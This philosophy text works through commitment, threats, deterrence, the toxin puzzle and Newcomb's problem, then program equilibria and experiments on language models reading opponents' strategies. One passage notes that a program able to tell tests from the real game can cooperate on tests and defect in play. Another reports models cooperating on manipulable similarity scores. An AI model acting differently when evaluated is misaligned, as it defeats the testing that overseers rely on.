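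This avoids the reversal because, after the harvest, returning to his old preferences would lead the farmer to break his word, which would be a loss by his new preferences. MacIntosh also makes the new preferences conditional. The farmer comes to care about keeping commitments to people whose behaviour the commitment could influence, so he would not feel bound if he learned that his neighbour would have helped him anyway. The theory needs no special rule about past commitments, because the farmer always does what will best satisfy the preferences he has at the time.

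Gauthier set aside attempts to change the situation so that helping would have the best consequences, calling them a dodge that would almost certainly leave the farmer worse off than a simple assurance. Changing the farmer's preferences alters him rather than his circumstances, but like a dodge, it removes the problem of doing what he has no forward-looking reason to do. A toxin agent who came to value carrying out her intentions might still collect the million, but she would have a reason to drink, like the heroic types whom Mele excludes.

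A more practical worry is whether anyone can do this at will. Most people can cultivate a concern for their word over years, but the farmer has a week and the toxin agent has until midnight. If they could acquire a preference because it would be profitable, it is not obvious why they couldn't acquire a profitable belief the same way, and Kavka's argument assumes they can't. Some philosophers also think it is bad faith to change one's values for gain. MacIntosh replies that this position leads to contradictory advice, since a theory that tells people to do whatever serves their desires must also tell them to arrange to have desires that serve them better. Parfit would see no contradiction, because he can say that arranging for the new state and acting from it are different acts, and that the first is rational and the second irrational.

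MacIntosh's proposal may be the most realistic description of people who keep their assurances even when doing so is a burden, because many of them care about keeping their word. It also explains why experiments on promise-keeping could not settle the dispute about reasons. Suppose that nine farmers in ten went back to help before moving to Florida. They might have valued honesty, felt grateful or disliked disappointing their neighbour, any of which would have given them an ordinary reason to help that Gauthier's farmer lacks. Even an experimenter who could rule out all such motives would learn only that people keep assurances from which they have nothing more to gain, which Gauthier would call rational and Parfit would call irrational.

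## Can a threat work if carrying it out would be irrational?

Someone who makes a successful threat never has to carry it out, because the other party gives way. The departing farmer, by contrast, still has something burdensome to do after his assurance succeeds and his neighbour helps him. Gauthier illustrates the contrast with another pair of farmers, who share a lane to the public road. The one who lives further along decides to stop helping with repairs, reasoning that the other needs the lane anyway and will repair it alone. The other threatens to let it fall apart. If the threat works, both keep repairing the lane. Otherwise, the farmer who made it must either repair the lane alone, which he would prefer, or do without a usable lane.

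Gauthier uses "threat" to mean a stated intention to respond to someone in a way that would leave both sides worse off. "If you don't help me, I won't help you" is not a threat in this sense, because withholding help doesn't leave the speaker worse off.

### The baker and her rival

Game theorists study such threats with an entry game. Suppose a woman (the incumbent) owns the only bakery in town, and a rival (the entrant) is deciding whether to open another. If he does, she can accommodate him by sharing the market or fight him by selling below cost.

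| | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| He stays out | 10 | 0 |
| He enters and she accommodates | 4 | 3 |
| He enters and she fights | 1 | −2 |

She wants him to believe that she would fight. We can use backward induction, the method sophisticated Ulysses used to plan his voyage, to work out whether he should. Once the rival has opened his shop, she gets 4 by accommodating and 1 by fighting, so she accommodates. He foresees this and expects 3 from entering and 0 from staying out, so he enters.

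Another pair of plans looks stable. The rival plans to stay out, and the baker plans to fight if he enters. He would lose 2 by entering, and she loses nothing by planning to fight, since she never has to do it. Neither of them can do better by changing plans alone, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. The game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter condition, subgame perfection. A subgame is roughly what remains of a game from a given choice onwards. Plans are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. This pair fails the condition because, after the rival enters, all that remains is the baker's choice between 4 and 1, and her plan would have her take the 1.

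Selten's condition assumes that she will choose by the consequences from that moment on, as Hume's farmers assume about each other, so it doesn't show that she can't fight. If she would fight for some other reason, her rival should stay out, and he doesn't have to be certain that she would. If she fights with probability f, entering is worth 3(1 − f) − 2f = 3 − 5f to him, so he stays out if f is above 0.6.

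### Making the threat believable

The baker can make herself willing to fight by making accommodation worse for herself. Before her rival decides, she deposits 4 with a lawyer, who will give it to charity if she accommodates the rival. Accommodating is now worth 0 to her and fighting is still worth 1, so she would fight. Her rival sees this and stays out, so she gets 10 and keeps her deposit.

The plan fails if her rival doesn't hear of the deposit or enters anyway. If the probability of this is q, committing herself is worth 10(1 − q) + q = 10 − 9q, compared with 4 if she does nothing, so committing is better when q is below two thirds. Even if half of all rivals ignored such deposits, making one would be worth 5.5.

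The economist Thomas Schelling described many ways to commit oneself. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) summarises the results as showing that someone who wants to deter others may gain from having fewer options, lacking information or being irrational. The baker could sign a contract with her customers to undercut any competitor, or cultivate a reputation for losing her temper. She could also hand the decision to what Kavka calls a retaliation-agent, either a person known to be eager to punish or a machine that retaliates automatically.

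Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, adds that leaving the other side uncertain what will happen may be enough. Since f only has to exceed 0.6, the baker could use a machine that starts a price war with 70% probability. Her rival would still stay out if he understood the odds. If he entered anyway, she could expect 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 rather than 1.

Most of these methods bind the baker, as the rope bound Ulysses. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour believe that Gauthier's calculations about deterrence make sense only when a precommitment guarantees that the threatener will retaliate. Philosophers disagree about whether the baker could make her threat work with only an intention to fight.

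### Right to intend and wrong to do

Kavka raised this question about nuclear weapons five years before he published the toxin puzzle. He imagines a nation that can probably prevent a devastating attack only by intending to retaliate. It can't bluff, because its enemy would probably find out through leaks or spies. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation's leaders know they would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

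Kavka concludes that it would be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. This conflicts with the common view that it is wrong to intend a wrong act, even conditionally. For example, a man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly a better person if the insult never comes. Kavka answers that deterrent intentions are unusual, because their purpose is to prevent the situation in which the agent would act on them. The leaders may have no desire to retaliate. Their intention also affects what the enemy does, and Kavka thinks that when so many lives depend on this effect, it outweighs a small risk of having to retaliate.

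But Kavka doubts that good and rational leaders could form the intention, for much the same reason he later gave about the toxin. They would first have to change their values, perhaps through re-education, until they cared more about revenge than about innocent lives. He compares them to a lazy student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. He thinks the leaders could be morally right to corrupt themselves in this way, and that leaders who were already vengeful enough could be wrong to reform.

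A deterrent intention may be harder to detect than an intention to drink the toxin, because preparations are weaker evidence of it. A government can build missiles and train crews without deciding whether it would ever launch them. Lewis warns against inferring a government's intentions from its war plans, since planners prepare options that nobody intends to use.

### Does a rational threat make retaliation rational?

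In 1984 Gauthier argued that retaliating could be rational. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, takes a similar position, holding that a legitimate threat needs no separate justification when the time comes to carry it out. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs one of Gauthier's arguments roughly like this:

1. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
2. It is rational to intend to retaliate, because the intention will probably prevent an attack.
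3. So it must be rational to retaliate.

MacIntosh observes that this sounds like inferring that something is true because it would be useful if it were. He also discusses an objection by Mark Vorobej, who reverses the argument. Vorobej argues that retaliating is irrational, so by the first step it is also irrational to intend to retaliate. He gets the premise that retaliating is irrational by applying Gauthier's own standard after the attack, when the most useful disposition is one against retaliating. MacIntosh made the same complaint about the farmer who has already received his help.

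Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, finds another argument in Gauthier's article, based on the agent's integrity. If she formed her intention rationally and she has not changed, it seems odd to call her irrational for acting on it. Kroon replies that this agent would normally refuse to do vicious and pointless harm, so it is hard to see how she kept her integrity when she formed the intention.

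Lewis rejects the first step of Gauthier's argument, that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. He answers that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so he can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second, even though the first may unfortunately cause the second.

Lewis also considers a better argument for Gauthier's side. To really intend to fight, the baker must acquire something that would motivate her to do it, presumably a desire. Just saying "I shall" in a determined tone isn't enough. Fighting would then satisfy one of her desires, so it would be rational. Lewis replies that if the new desire doesn't fit with everything else she wants, fighting would be rational only in a minimal sense.

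This reply also raises a problem for MacIntosh, who thinks the agent should change her preferences, as he recommended to the farmer. Suppose the baker comes to enjoy punishing competitors, which adds 4 to the value of fighting. Fighting is then worth 5 to her and accommodating 4, so she will fight, and a rival who knows this will stay out. MacIntosh would call the fight rational. Lewis could say that she still wants a profitable bakery, and that fighting satisfies her new taste but frustrates most of what she cares about. Whether Lewis is right depends on how strong the new desire is and how much of her life it affects, and we can't infer that from the figure of 4.

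Even if Lewis is right about the two acts, one can still ask what sort of person could form the intention. Kavka thinks that she would have to be irrational or corrupt. Kroon defends the view that a fully rational agent could form it while knowing that it would be irrational to retaliate. Lewis calls such a person a strange mixture of good and evil and sees no need for an overall verdict on her. (Kroon reports that Lewis, in conversation, said he agreed with Kavka's side only if the standard for full rationality was very high.)

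Lewis also doubts that actual nuclear deterrence is paradoxical. After an attack, a commander would not know how much of his country was left, or whether a counterattack might save it. He could therefore intend to strike back only if doing so seemed right at the time, and that would be frightening enough to deter any enemy. Kroon thinks real governments did adopt the policy of pure retaliation, at least as a last resort. If Lewis is right, the paradox is rarer than philosophers' interest in it suggests, but it remains for the baker because she knows exactly what a price war will cost her.

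### Gauthier withdraws his defence

By 1994, Gauthier no longer thought that if a threat was useful to make, it was rational to carry out. He proposed a test that compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, and the baker's threat fails this test. If her rival enters and she fights, she gets 1, but she would have had 4 if she had never threatened him. She should therefore accommodate him, and since she knows this beforehand, she can't sincerely threaten to fight.

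Gauthier argues, as he did when releasing the unlucky farmer from his assurance, that keeping the commitment would ignore what the agent has since learned about it. The farmer whose neighbour has come to help has learned nothing that would release him from his assurance, because it worked as he hoped.

This is no more convincing for the baker than it was for the unlucky farmer. If she knew that one rival in ten would ignore her threat, making it was worth 9.1 to her and saying nothing was worth 4, and those figures are still correct after a rival has entered. MacIntosh points out that someone who reasons as Gauthier did in 1984 would carry out the threat as long as she still thought she had been right about the odds.

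It does seem foolish for her to fight, perhaps because neither she nor her rival wants it. Accommodating gives her 4 and her rival 3, while fighting gives them 1 and −2. When a farmer breaks an assurance, by contrast, his neighbour loses. Gauthier means to set aside what people owe each other, but it may still influence how readers react to the two cases.

### Threats as a policy

Gauthier partly restores the rationality of threats by letting the agent adopt a policy, as he did for the unlucky farmer. His example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating on a particular occasion may lose money, even counting the effect on the firm's reputation, but the firm may still be better off than it would have been without the policy.

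Suppose the baker owns shops in ten towns and faces a different rival in each. If she threatens no one, she accommodates all ten and gets 40. If she threatens every rival and fights the ones who enter, she gets 100 − 9n, where n is the number who enter. Six entrants leave her with 46 and seven leave her with 37. She can therefore accept a loss in each town where she fights, as long as she expects no more than six rivals to enter.

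Backward induction gives a different result. In the tenth town she has no later rival to deter, so she accommodates. Fighting in the ninth town would therefore not deter the tenth rival, so she has no reason to fight there either, and the ninth rival knows this. The same reasoning applies back to the first town. Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because hardly anyone expects a real chain to give way everywhere. On Gauthier's account, she can rationally fight even in the tenth town, where she has no reputation left to protect, if the policy as a whole has left her better off.

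A policy can't justify what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the person who carried it out. Suppose the baker would lose 1,000 by fighting, and only one rival in 1,000 would ignore her threat. Threatening a rival is then worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, more than twice what she gets by accommodating him. But if she ever had to fight, she would finish with at most 90 − 1,000 = −910, compared with 40 if she had never had the policy. By Gauthier's test she would not fight, so she can't sincerely make the threat. Nuclear retaliation is the obvious example, so Gauthier's policies do not restore his original defence of deterrence.

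MacIntosh objects that this theory protects people from a very unlikely disaster by exposing them to a nearly certain one. A leader who reasons as Gauthier now recommends will be attacked if only a sincere threat to retaliate would prevent the attack. Gauthier accepts that a rational agent can't form certain useful intentions.

MacIntosh also argues that the theory is inconsistent. The leader could have someone brainwash her into wanting revenge. Since this would probably save her country, Gauthier's theory implies that she should do it. MacIntosh thinks the theory also forbids it, because she would end up with an intention that the theory counts as irrational. This doesn't seem to follow. A limit on the intentions she can form by deliberating need not forbid her to acquire one by other means, and once she wanted revenge, retaliating might serve her new aims. But the example does cause trouble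 for Gauthier. He complained that the orthodox view requires the toxin agent to outwit her own rationality, and his view would require the same of a leader who needs an apocalyptic threat.

### Are threats different from assurances?

The figures for the baker and for the two farmers from the previous section show how far Gauthier's distinction applies. In each row below, the agent has made the commitment and it is now time to act on it.

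| | Does the costly act | Backs out | Had never committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer whose neighbour has helped | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Baker whose rival has entered | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Farmer whose neighbour has helped, but who was unlucky | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Someone who considers only future consequences will back out in every row. Someone who reasons as Gauthier did in 1984 will carry out the commitment in every row, provided she could expect to benefit from it when she made it. Neither treats threats and assurances differently. Gauthier's 1994 test compares the first column with the last, so it supports carrying out the commitment only in the top row. The unlucky farmer gave an assurance, but the test gives the same result for him as for the baker. As MacIntosh says of a similar case, an assurance that may turn out badly has the structure of a threat. Gauthier's test therefore separates commitments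 that have turned out well, which include most assurances, from those that have not, which include most threats.

MacIntosh suggests that Gauthier may distinguish the two cases by whether the agent has a consolation. The farmer in the top row gives up 2 by helping, but he can tell himself that he is still better off than if he had given no assurance. The baker can't console himself this way. MacIntosh doubts that this difference is enough to make one act rational and the other irrational, since both agents knowingly turn down something better. The baker gives up 3 by fighting, only slightly more than the farmer does by helping.

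Gauthier mentions in passing another difference that may be more important. The neighbour gains from the farmer's assurance, so she wants him to be able to give it, but the rival loses from the baker's threat, since he gets 0 if he gives way and would get 3 if she could not threaten him. He therefore has a reason to become someone who ignores threats. If the baker knew that he would enter whatever she did, q would be 1 and a commitment to fight would be worth 1 to her instead of 4, so she would not make it. Gauthier suggests that for this reason threats, unlike assurances, might be altogether irrational among fully rational people.

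But committing to resist threats is also risky. If the baker has already made her deposit, a rival who enters on principle gets −2 instead of the 0 he would have got by staying out. By Gauthier's test he should back down, unless his policy of resisting has benefited him elsewhere. If both have such policies, the result depends on who commits first and whether the other finds out in time.

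## What must a predictor detect, and how reliably?

The toxin billionaire, a cautious lender and Newcomb's predictor all reward an agent for something they find out about her, but each looks for something different. A predictor can go by at least four things:

- A present intention. The billionaire's scanner checks at midnight whether the agent then intends to drink the toxin.
- A lasting disposition. A lender who studies a borrower's record wants to know how she tends to behave when a debt falls due.
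- The future act. Newcomb's predictor forecasts which boxes the agent will take.
- The agent's program, meaning the complete instructions that will produce her choice. Two computer programs can receive each other's code before they act.

These overlap, since someone forecasting an act will usually look at intentions and habits too, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If the agent sincerely intends at midnight to drink and changes her mind at noon, the scanner's reading was still correct. If a reliable borrower defaults once, the lender may still have been right about her disposition. But if Newcomb's predictor forecasts one-boxing and the agent takes both boxes, the predictor was wrong, however sincere she was when it examined her.

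### Changing one's mind after the reading

Suppose the toxin prize is $1,000,000 and the illness costs the agent $100,000. She sincerely forms the intention to drink, but she doesn't always carry out such intentions. The table gives her average winnings, less the cost of any illness, for two hosts who each judge correctly 99% of the time. One pays if he detects the intention, and the other pays if he predicts that she will drink.

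| Probability that she drinks | Host reads the intention | Host predicts the drinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $890,000 | $890,000 |
| 0.4 | $950,000 | $362,000 |
| 0.1 | $980,000 | $98,000 |

The hosts are equally generous to someone who always follows through. With the host who reads intentions, each change of mind saves her $100,000, because it comes after the only fact he cares about. The host who predicts the drinking has to foresee her change of mind as well, and 99 times in 100 he does. (None of this helps someone who plans the change of mind in advance, since she doesn't have the intention in the first place.)

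A last-minute change of mind can also fool a predictor who relies on dispositions, but only if it is out of character. A borrower with a good record can get a loan and default once. If she defaults whenever she would profit, she has a different disposition, and lenders will soon see it in her record.

The billionaire doesn't care whether anybody drinks the toxin, whereas the neighbour in Hume's example wants help with her harvest. Suppose she loses 2 by helping the farmer, gains 6 if he helps her in return, and he keeps a sincere assurance with probability f. Helping him is then worth 6f − 2 to her, so she gains on average if f is above one third, even if he often changes his mind. But if farmers keep fewer than one sincere assurance in three, she has no reason to reward sincerity and will look for better evidence of what they are going to do. Few people who want an act will keep rewarding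 the intention if it often isn't carried out.

### Behaviour games and disposition games

Barnes (1997), in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, uses this difference to compare theories. He calls Newcomb's problem a behaviour game, because the reward depends on a forecast of what the player will do. He calls the toxin puzzle a disposition game, because the reward depends on the player's state of mind. One kind of game is easily turned into the other. Barnes notes that the toxin puzzle would become a behaviour game if the billionaire paid based on a direct prediction that the agent would drink.

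Barnes then asks whether people do better if they accept the orthodox theory, on which an agent should judge each act by its consequences, or a revisionist theory such as Gauthier's. He claims that revisionists do only slightly better in behaviour games, and that orthodox agents do significantly better in disposition games. Kavka's argument, by contrast, implies that revisionists would win the toxin prize and orthodox agents would win nothing.

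His argument relies on weakness of will, by which he means choosing something other than what one believes one has best reason to do. An orthodox agent can cultivate such a weakness on purpose, most obviously by forming a habit. Suppose she trains herself to follow through on her resolutions, even though she thinks this is irrational once they have lost their point. In Newcomb's problem, the habit will usually make her take one box, so she does nearly as well as a revisionist. In the toxin puzzle, it gives her the disposition that the host pays for, and she may still overcome it the next day and not drink, whereas a revisionist who thinks it rational to drink will drink every time.

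The table shows how much this could be worth. With the host who reads intentions, a revisionist who always drinks averages $890,000, and an orthodox agent whose habit makes her drink four times in ten averages $950,000. But with the host who predicts the drinking, that orthodox agent averages only $362,000, far more than marginally worse. To do well with both hosts, she needs a weak habit with the first and a strong one with the second. Barnes accepts that orthodox agents would have to control the strength of their resolve from one situation to another, and that acquiring this skill is a burden.

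It is also doubtful that a weak enough habit amounts to an intention. Barnes counts any property that tends to cause an act as a disposition to do it, and an agent can have such a property even if everyone predicts that she won't act on it. But on Mele's account, she can't intend to drink if she is convinced she won't even try. So the orthodox agent has to be unsure whether she will overcome her habit, and staying unsure gets harder as she becomes more skilled at overcoming it.

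Barnes has a better reply to the complaint that a perfectly rational agent would have no weaknesses to use. He thinks that critics of the orthodox theory who generously assume perfect rationality are assuming that the agent lacks a useful skill, and that a perfectly rational agent is not the best kind of agent to be. He also sets aside games in which the host rewards people for the theory they hold. If a host gave a dollar to everyone who agrees with Gauthier and punched everyone who doesn't, that would not be an argument for Gauthier's theory.

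### Cooperators who recognise one another

Gauthier's best-known theory, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), is about people who try to detect each other's dispositions. Its central case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose independently whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

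A straightforward maximiser always defects, while a constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with people disposed to cooperate with her. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, stresses that a constrained maximiser acts on this disposition only when she expects to do better by cooperating than she would if nobody cooperated, so she has to estimate how likely the other player is to cooperate.

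We can assign a value of 1 to exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 to mutual cooperation, 1/3 to mutual defection and 0 to being exploited. If a constrained maximiser thinks the other player will cooperate with probability c, cooperating is worth 2c/3 to her. She compares this with the 1/3 each player gets from mutual defection, so she cooperates if c is above one half. A straightforward maximiser compares it with what he would get by defecting, c + (1 − c)/3, which is always higher, so he defects.

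Whether constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers depends on how well people can tell the two types apart. Let u2 be the value of mutual cooperation, u1 the value of mutual defection, and r the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, with probability q she mistakes him for a cooperator and he exploits her. In all other cases both players defect.

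1. A constrained maximiser starts from u1. With probability rp she gains u2 − u1 from mutual cooperation, and with probability (1 − r)q she loses u1 to a defector. Her expected value is u1 + rp(u2 − u1) − (1 − r)qu1.
2. A straightforward maximiser also starts from u1. With probability rq he gains 1 − u1 by exploiting a cooperator. His expected value is u1 + rq(1 − u1).
3. She does better than he does when rp(u2 − u1) exceeds rq(1 − u1) + (1 − r)qu1.
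4. Dividing both sides by rq(u2 − u1) gives the condition: p/q > (1 − u1)/(u2 − u1) + (1 − r)u1/(r(u2 − u1)).

The first term on the right compares what a defector gains from a cooperator with what cooperators gain from each other. The second reflects what cooperators lose to defectors, and it grows as cooperators become rarer. With the values above, the condition is p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r. The ratio p/q must exceed 3 if half the population are constrained maximisers, about 2.1 if nine in ten are, and 11 if one in ten is.

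Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers and that p is 0.6. If q is 0.15, constrained maximisers average about 0.41 and straightforward maximisers 0.38. If q rises to 0.25, the averages are 0.39 and 0.42, so defectors do better. A cautious cooperator can miss many opportunities to cooperate and still do better than a defector. For example, if p is only 0.3 but q is 0.05, the ratio of p to q is 6, which is more than enough to favour constrained maximisation.

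The one-boxer's calculation in Newcomb's problem works even with a predictor barely better than a coin toss. Gauthier's cooperators need much better information, because a mistake can leave them worse off than if they had trusted nobody. The first term in the condition is always greater than 1, since u2 is less than 1. Someone who can't tell cooperators from defectors is at least as likely to trust a defector as to achieve mutual cooperation with another cooperator, so her ratio is at most 1. Being a constrained maximiser is therefore never advantageous among people who can't tell the two types apart.

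The calculation assumes that a player who has the cooperative disposition will still have it when she acts. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) argues that if she could drop it at the last moment, the other player would gain no assurance from recognising it. As with the farmer, he asks whether the disposition is a fixed mechanism or a new preference. The other player can rely on either, and p would fall only if she could drop the disposition before acting, so the answer matters more for Gauthier's account of reasons than for his calculation.

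### How good would people have to be?

Whether people can read each other this well is an empirical question. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let small groups of strangers talk for half an hour before playing one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with each other, and asked them to predict one another's choices. The strangers did better than chance, which is encouraging for Gauthier, but his argument needs more than better-than-chance prediction.

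Suppose three quarters of a population are cooperators. A player who trusts everybody is right 75% of the time, but p and q are both 1, so the ratio is 1. Players who trust 90% of cooperators and 40% of defectors are right 82.5% of the time. Two cooperators then trust each other in 81% of their meetings, so the ratio is 0.81/0.4, or about 2.0. With the payoffs used above, it has to exceed 2.3. To achieve that while still trusting 90% of cooperators, players would have to trust fewer than 35% of defectors.

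A hit rate therefore means little unless we also know the proportion of people who cooperate and the separate error rates for cooperators and defectors. The setting also matters, because people who have talked for half an hour have had a chance to make promises and to start liking each other, and either could make their choices easier to predict than those of complete strangers.

### Programs that read each other

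Some of the difficulty would disappear if each player could see exactly how the other would decide. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program and each program receives the other's code before it acts. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Suppose two farmers must each decide whether to help the other. With the earlier figures, a farmer gets 6 if only the other helps, 4 if both help, 0 if neither does, and −2 if only he helps. In the ordinary game, both defect and get 0. Now suppose each submits a program that compares the other's program with its own text, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each farmer gets 4. A farmer who submits anything else gets 0 or −2, because the other's program defects.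 Neither gains by switching, so this is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect also form one, so transparency permits cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

The farmers achieve this by giving up the power to defect. Once a farmer has submitted his program, he has no further choice. Any change of mind would already have to be in the code, where the other program can detect it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) therefore describe such programs as commitment devices in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. A causal decision theorist can approve of submitting the cooperative program because the choice of program affects what the other program does. Newcomb's agent cannot affect the prediction when she faces the boxes.

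Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile. If one farmer renames a variable or adds a blank line, his program will behave as before, but the two programs will no longer be identical, so both will defect. Two people who separately wrote programs based on the same idea would each get 0.

It is also hard to write a program that can analyse unfamiliar code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse that code went so badly that the top three programs did not use it and played at random.

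### Proof and simulation

One repair is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", a program that searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot, however that program is written, because DupocBot cooperates only when the other program does too.

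DupocBot can cooperate with a copy of itself, even though each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same thing about it. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If there were a proof of it, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional from the code alone, so it can also prove that both cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that this still works when the search has a length limit, as long as the limit is high enough.

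A program that cooperates by default does worse. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Perhaps surprisingly, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, because Löb's theorem yields a proof that both defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code produces the other program, and swapping them throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects.

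These results describe what the programs would do if they completed their searches. The searches are finite but far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes by proving theorems about the programs.

Another repair is for each program to run the other and copy its choice. If the programs do only this, they never finish, because each has to run the other running it. In Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution, each program cooperates immediately with some small probability and otherwise simulates the other. Suppose this probability is 5%. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations lasts about 20 steps on average and always ends in cooperation, which every program in the chain then copies. Against a program that always defects, the simulator cooperates one time in twenty. A farmer who submits such a defector gets an average of 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 when he could have had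 4.

### What the reader cannot see

Full access to the code is rare, and partial access may not help at all. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other player but does whatever they like, the only stable outcomes (when nobody randomises) are those of the ordinary game. For the farmers, that means mutual defection. In practice, a player might be able to test a program but not see its code. A program that can distinguish the tests from the real game can then cooperate on every test and defect when the game begins.

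This is the same last-minute change of mind, built into the program. The other player can make her cooperation depend on the program's choice only if she can see the part of the program that settles it. Even a long and accurate report on the rest of the program would not let her do so.

Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with eight programs, including DupocBot. Programs that earned more became more common. With full transparency, every population they tried ended in complete cooperation. As they reduced what each program learned about the other, cooperation generally fell. The result depends partly on which programs they included, although three larger sets gave similar results.

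### Language models as readers

Language models can also interpret unfamiliar code, or even a strategy described in ordinary language. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of programs. This would avoid the need for exact matching or formal proof, but the models would occasionally make mistakes.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how common such mistakes are. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, classified 88.0% of them correctly when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84.2% when every name was a random string, so it was evidently following the logic and not just the names. Models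 made more mistakes about strategies that involved chance. As with human judges, though, we can't infer from overall accuracy how often a reader would trust a defector.

They also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs that could read an opponent's code, and let it revise them over ten rounds of competition. The programs relied most on the opponent's code in the first round and much less later, when the model was adapting each new program to what it had seen of the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it moved towards simple strategies that copy what the other player did before. Each contest lasted ten moves, so these strategies could reward cooperation without reading any code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that transparency itself sustained cooperation.

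In Glass's game, which has no repetition or code, one player either splits a sum of money equally or takes all of it. Each player's strategy is a short text in plain English. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and applied the strategy of the player with the money. Of nine strategies, the seven whose decisions depended on the other player's text took the top seven places. "Always share" came eighth and "always take" last. Glass wrote the strategies himself, and under his payoffs a player loses little by sharing, since receiving one share makes up for giving about five. The strategies were also binding, like the farmers' programs, because the players could not depart from their texts.

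The winning strategy was to share if and only if the other player would share. When two copies of this strategy meet, the rule is satisfied whether both share or both take, so it doesn't determine the outcome. The model chose sharing. DupocBot's cooperation follows from a theorem, whereas cooperation here depends on how the interpreter resolves the circularity.

Some agents may know only that they are alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each of nine language models how similar it was to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, and never at the highest scores. With only ten trials at each level, these percentages are rough.

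Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, much as an evidential decision theorist might. Most of these assumed that the other player would defect otherwise. With the farmers' payoffs, a score of b makes cooperating worth 6b − 2 and defecting worth 0, so cooperating looks better when b is above one third. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which raises the threshold to two thirds. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect.

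Kundu and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores that were random noise. Such a score is no evidence of what the other player will do, so even an evidential decision theorist who knew where it came from would ignore it. Anyone who can choose the score can exploit an agent that cooperates because of it.

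## Does a resolution made before the prediction justify taking one box after it?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent usually learns of the prediction only when the boxes are already in front of her. Suppose instead that she learns the rules on Monday. On Tuesday the predictor examines her and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and on Friday she chooses without seeing inside. She can now influence the prediction on Monday, before the predictor examines her.

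Many people who favour one box seem to be thinking of an agent who can commit herself before the prediction. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught were evidential decision theorists. The one-boxers argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the predictor puts a million dollars in it. Schwarz finds this argument most convincing when the agent knows in advance that she will face the problem.

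### Three ways the week can go

Suppose the predictor goes by the agent's resolution on Tuesday and reads it correctly nine times in ten.

| By Tuesday | On Friday | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| She has resolved to take one box | She takes one box | $900,000 |
| She plans to take both boxes | She takes both | $101,000 |
| She has resolved to take one box | She takes both | $901,000 |

The bottom row is possible because a change of mind on Friday comes too late to affect what the predictor read on Tuesday. But she can't plan that change, just as the toxin agent couldn't plan to change her mind after midnight. If she intends on Monday to resolve and then defect, she is in the middle row.

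The bottom row is also only $1,000 better than the top row, and only if changes of mind are almost impossible to foresee. If the predictor foresees a share g of them and treats those agents as two-boxers, people who resolve and then defect average $(901,000 − 800,000g), which is less than $900,000 when g is above one in 800.

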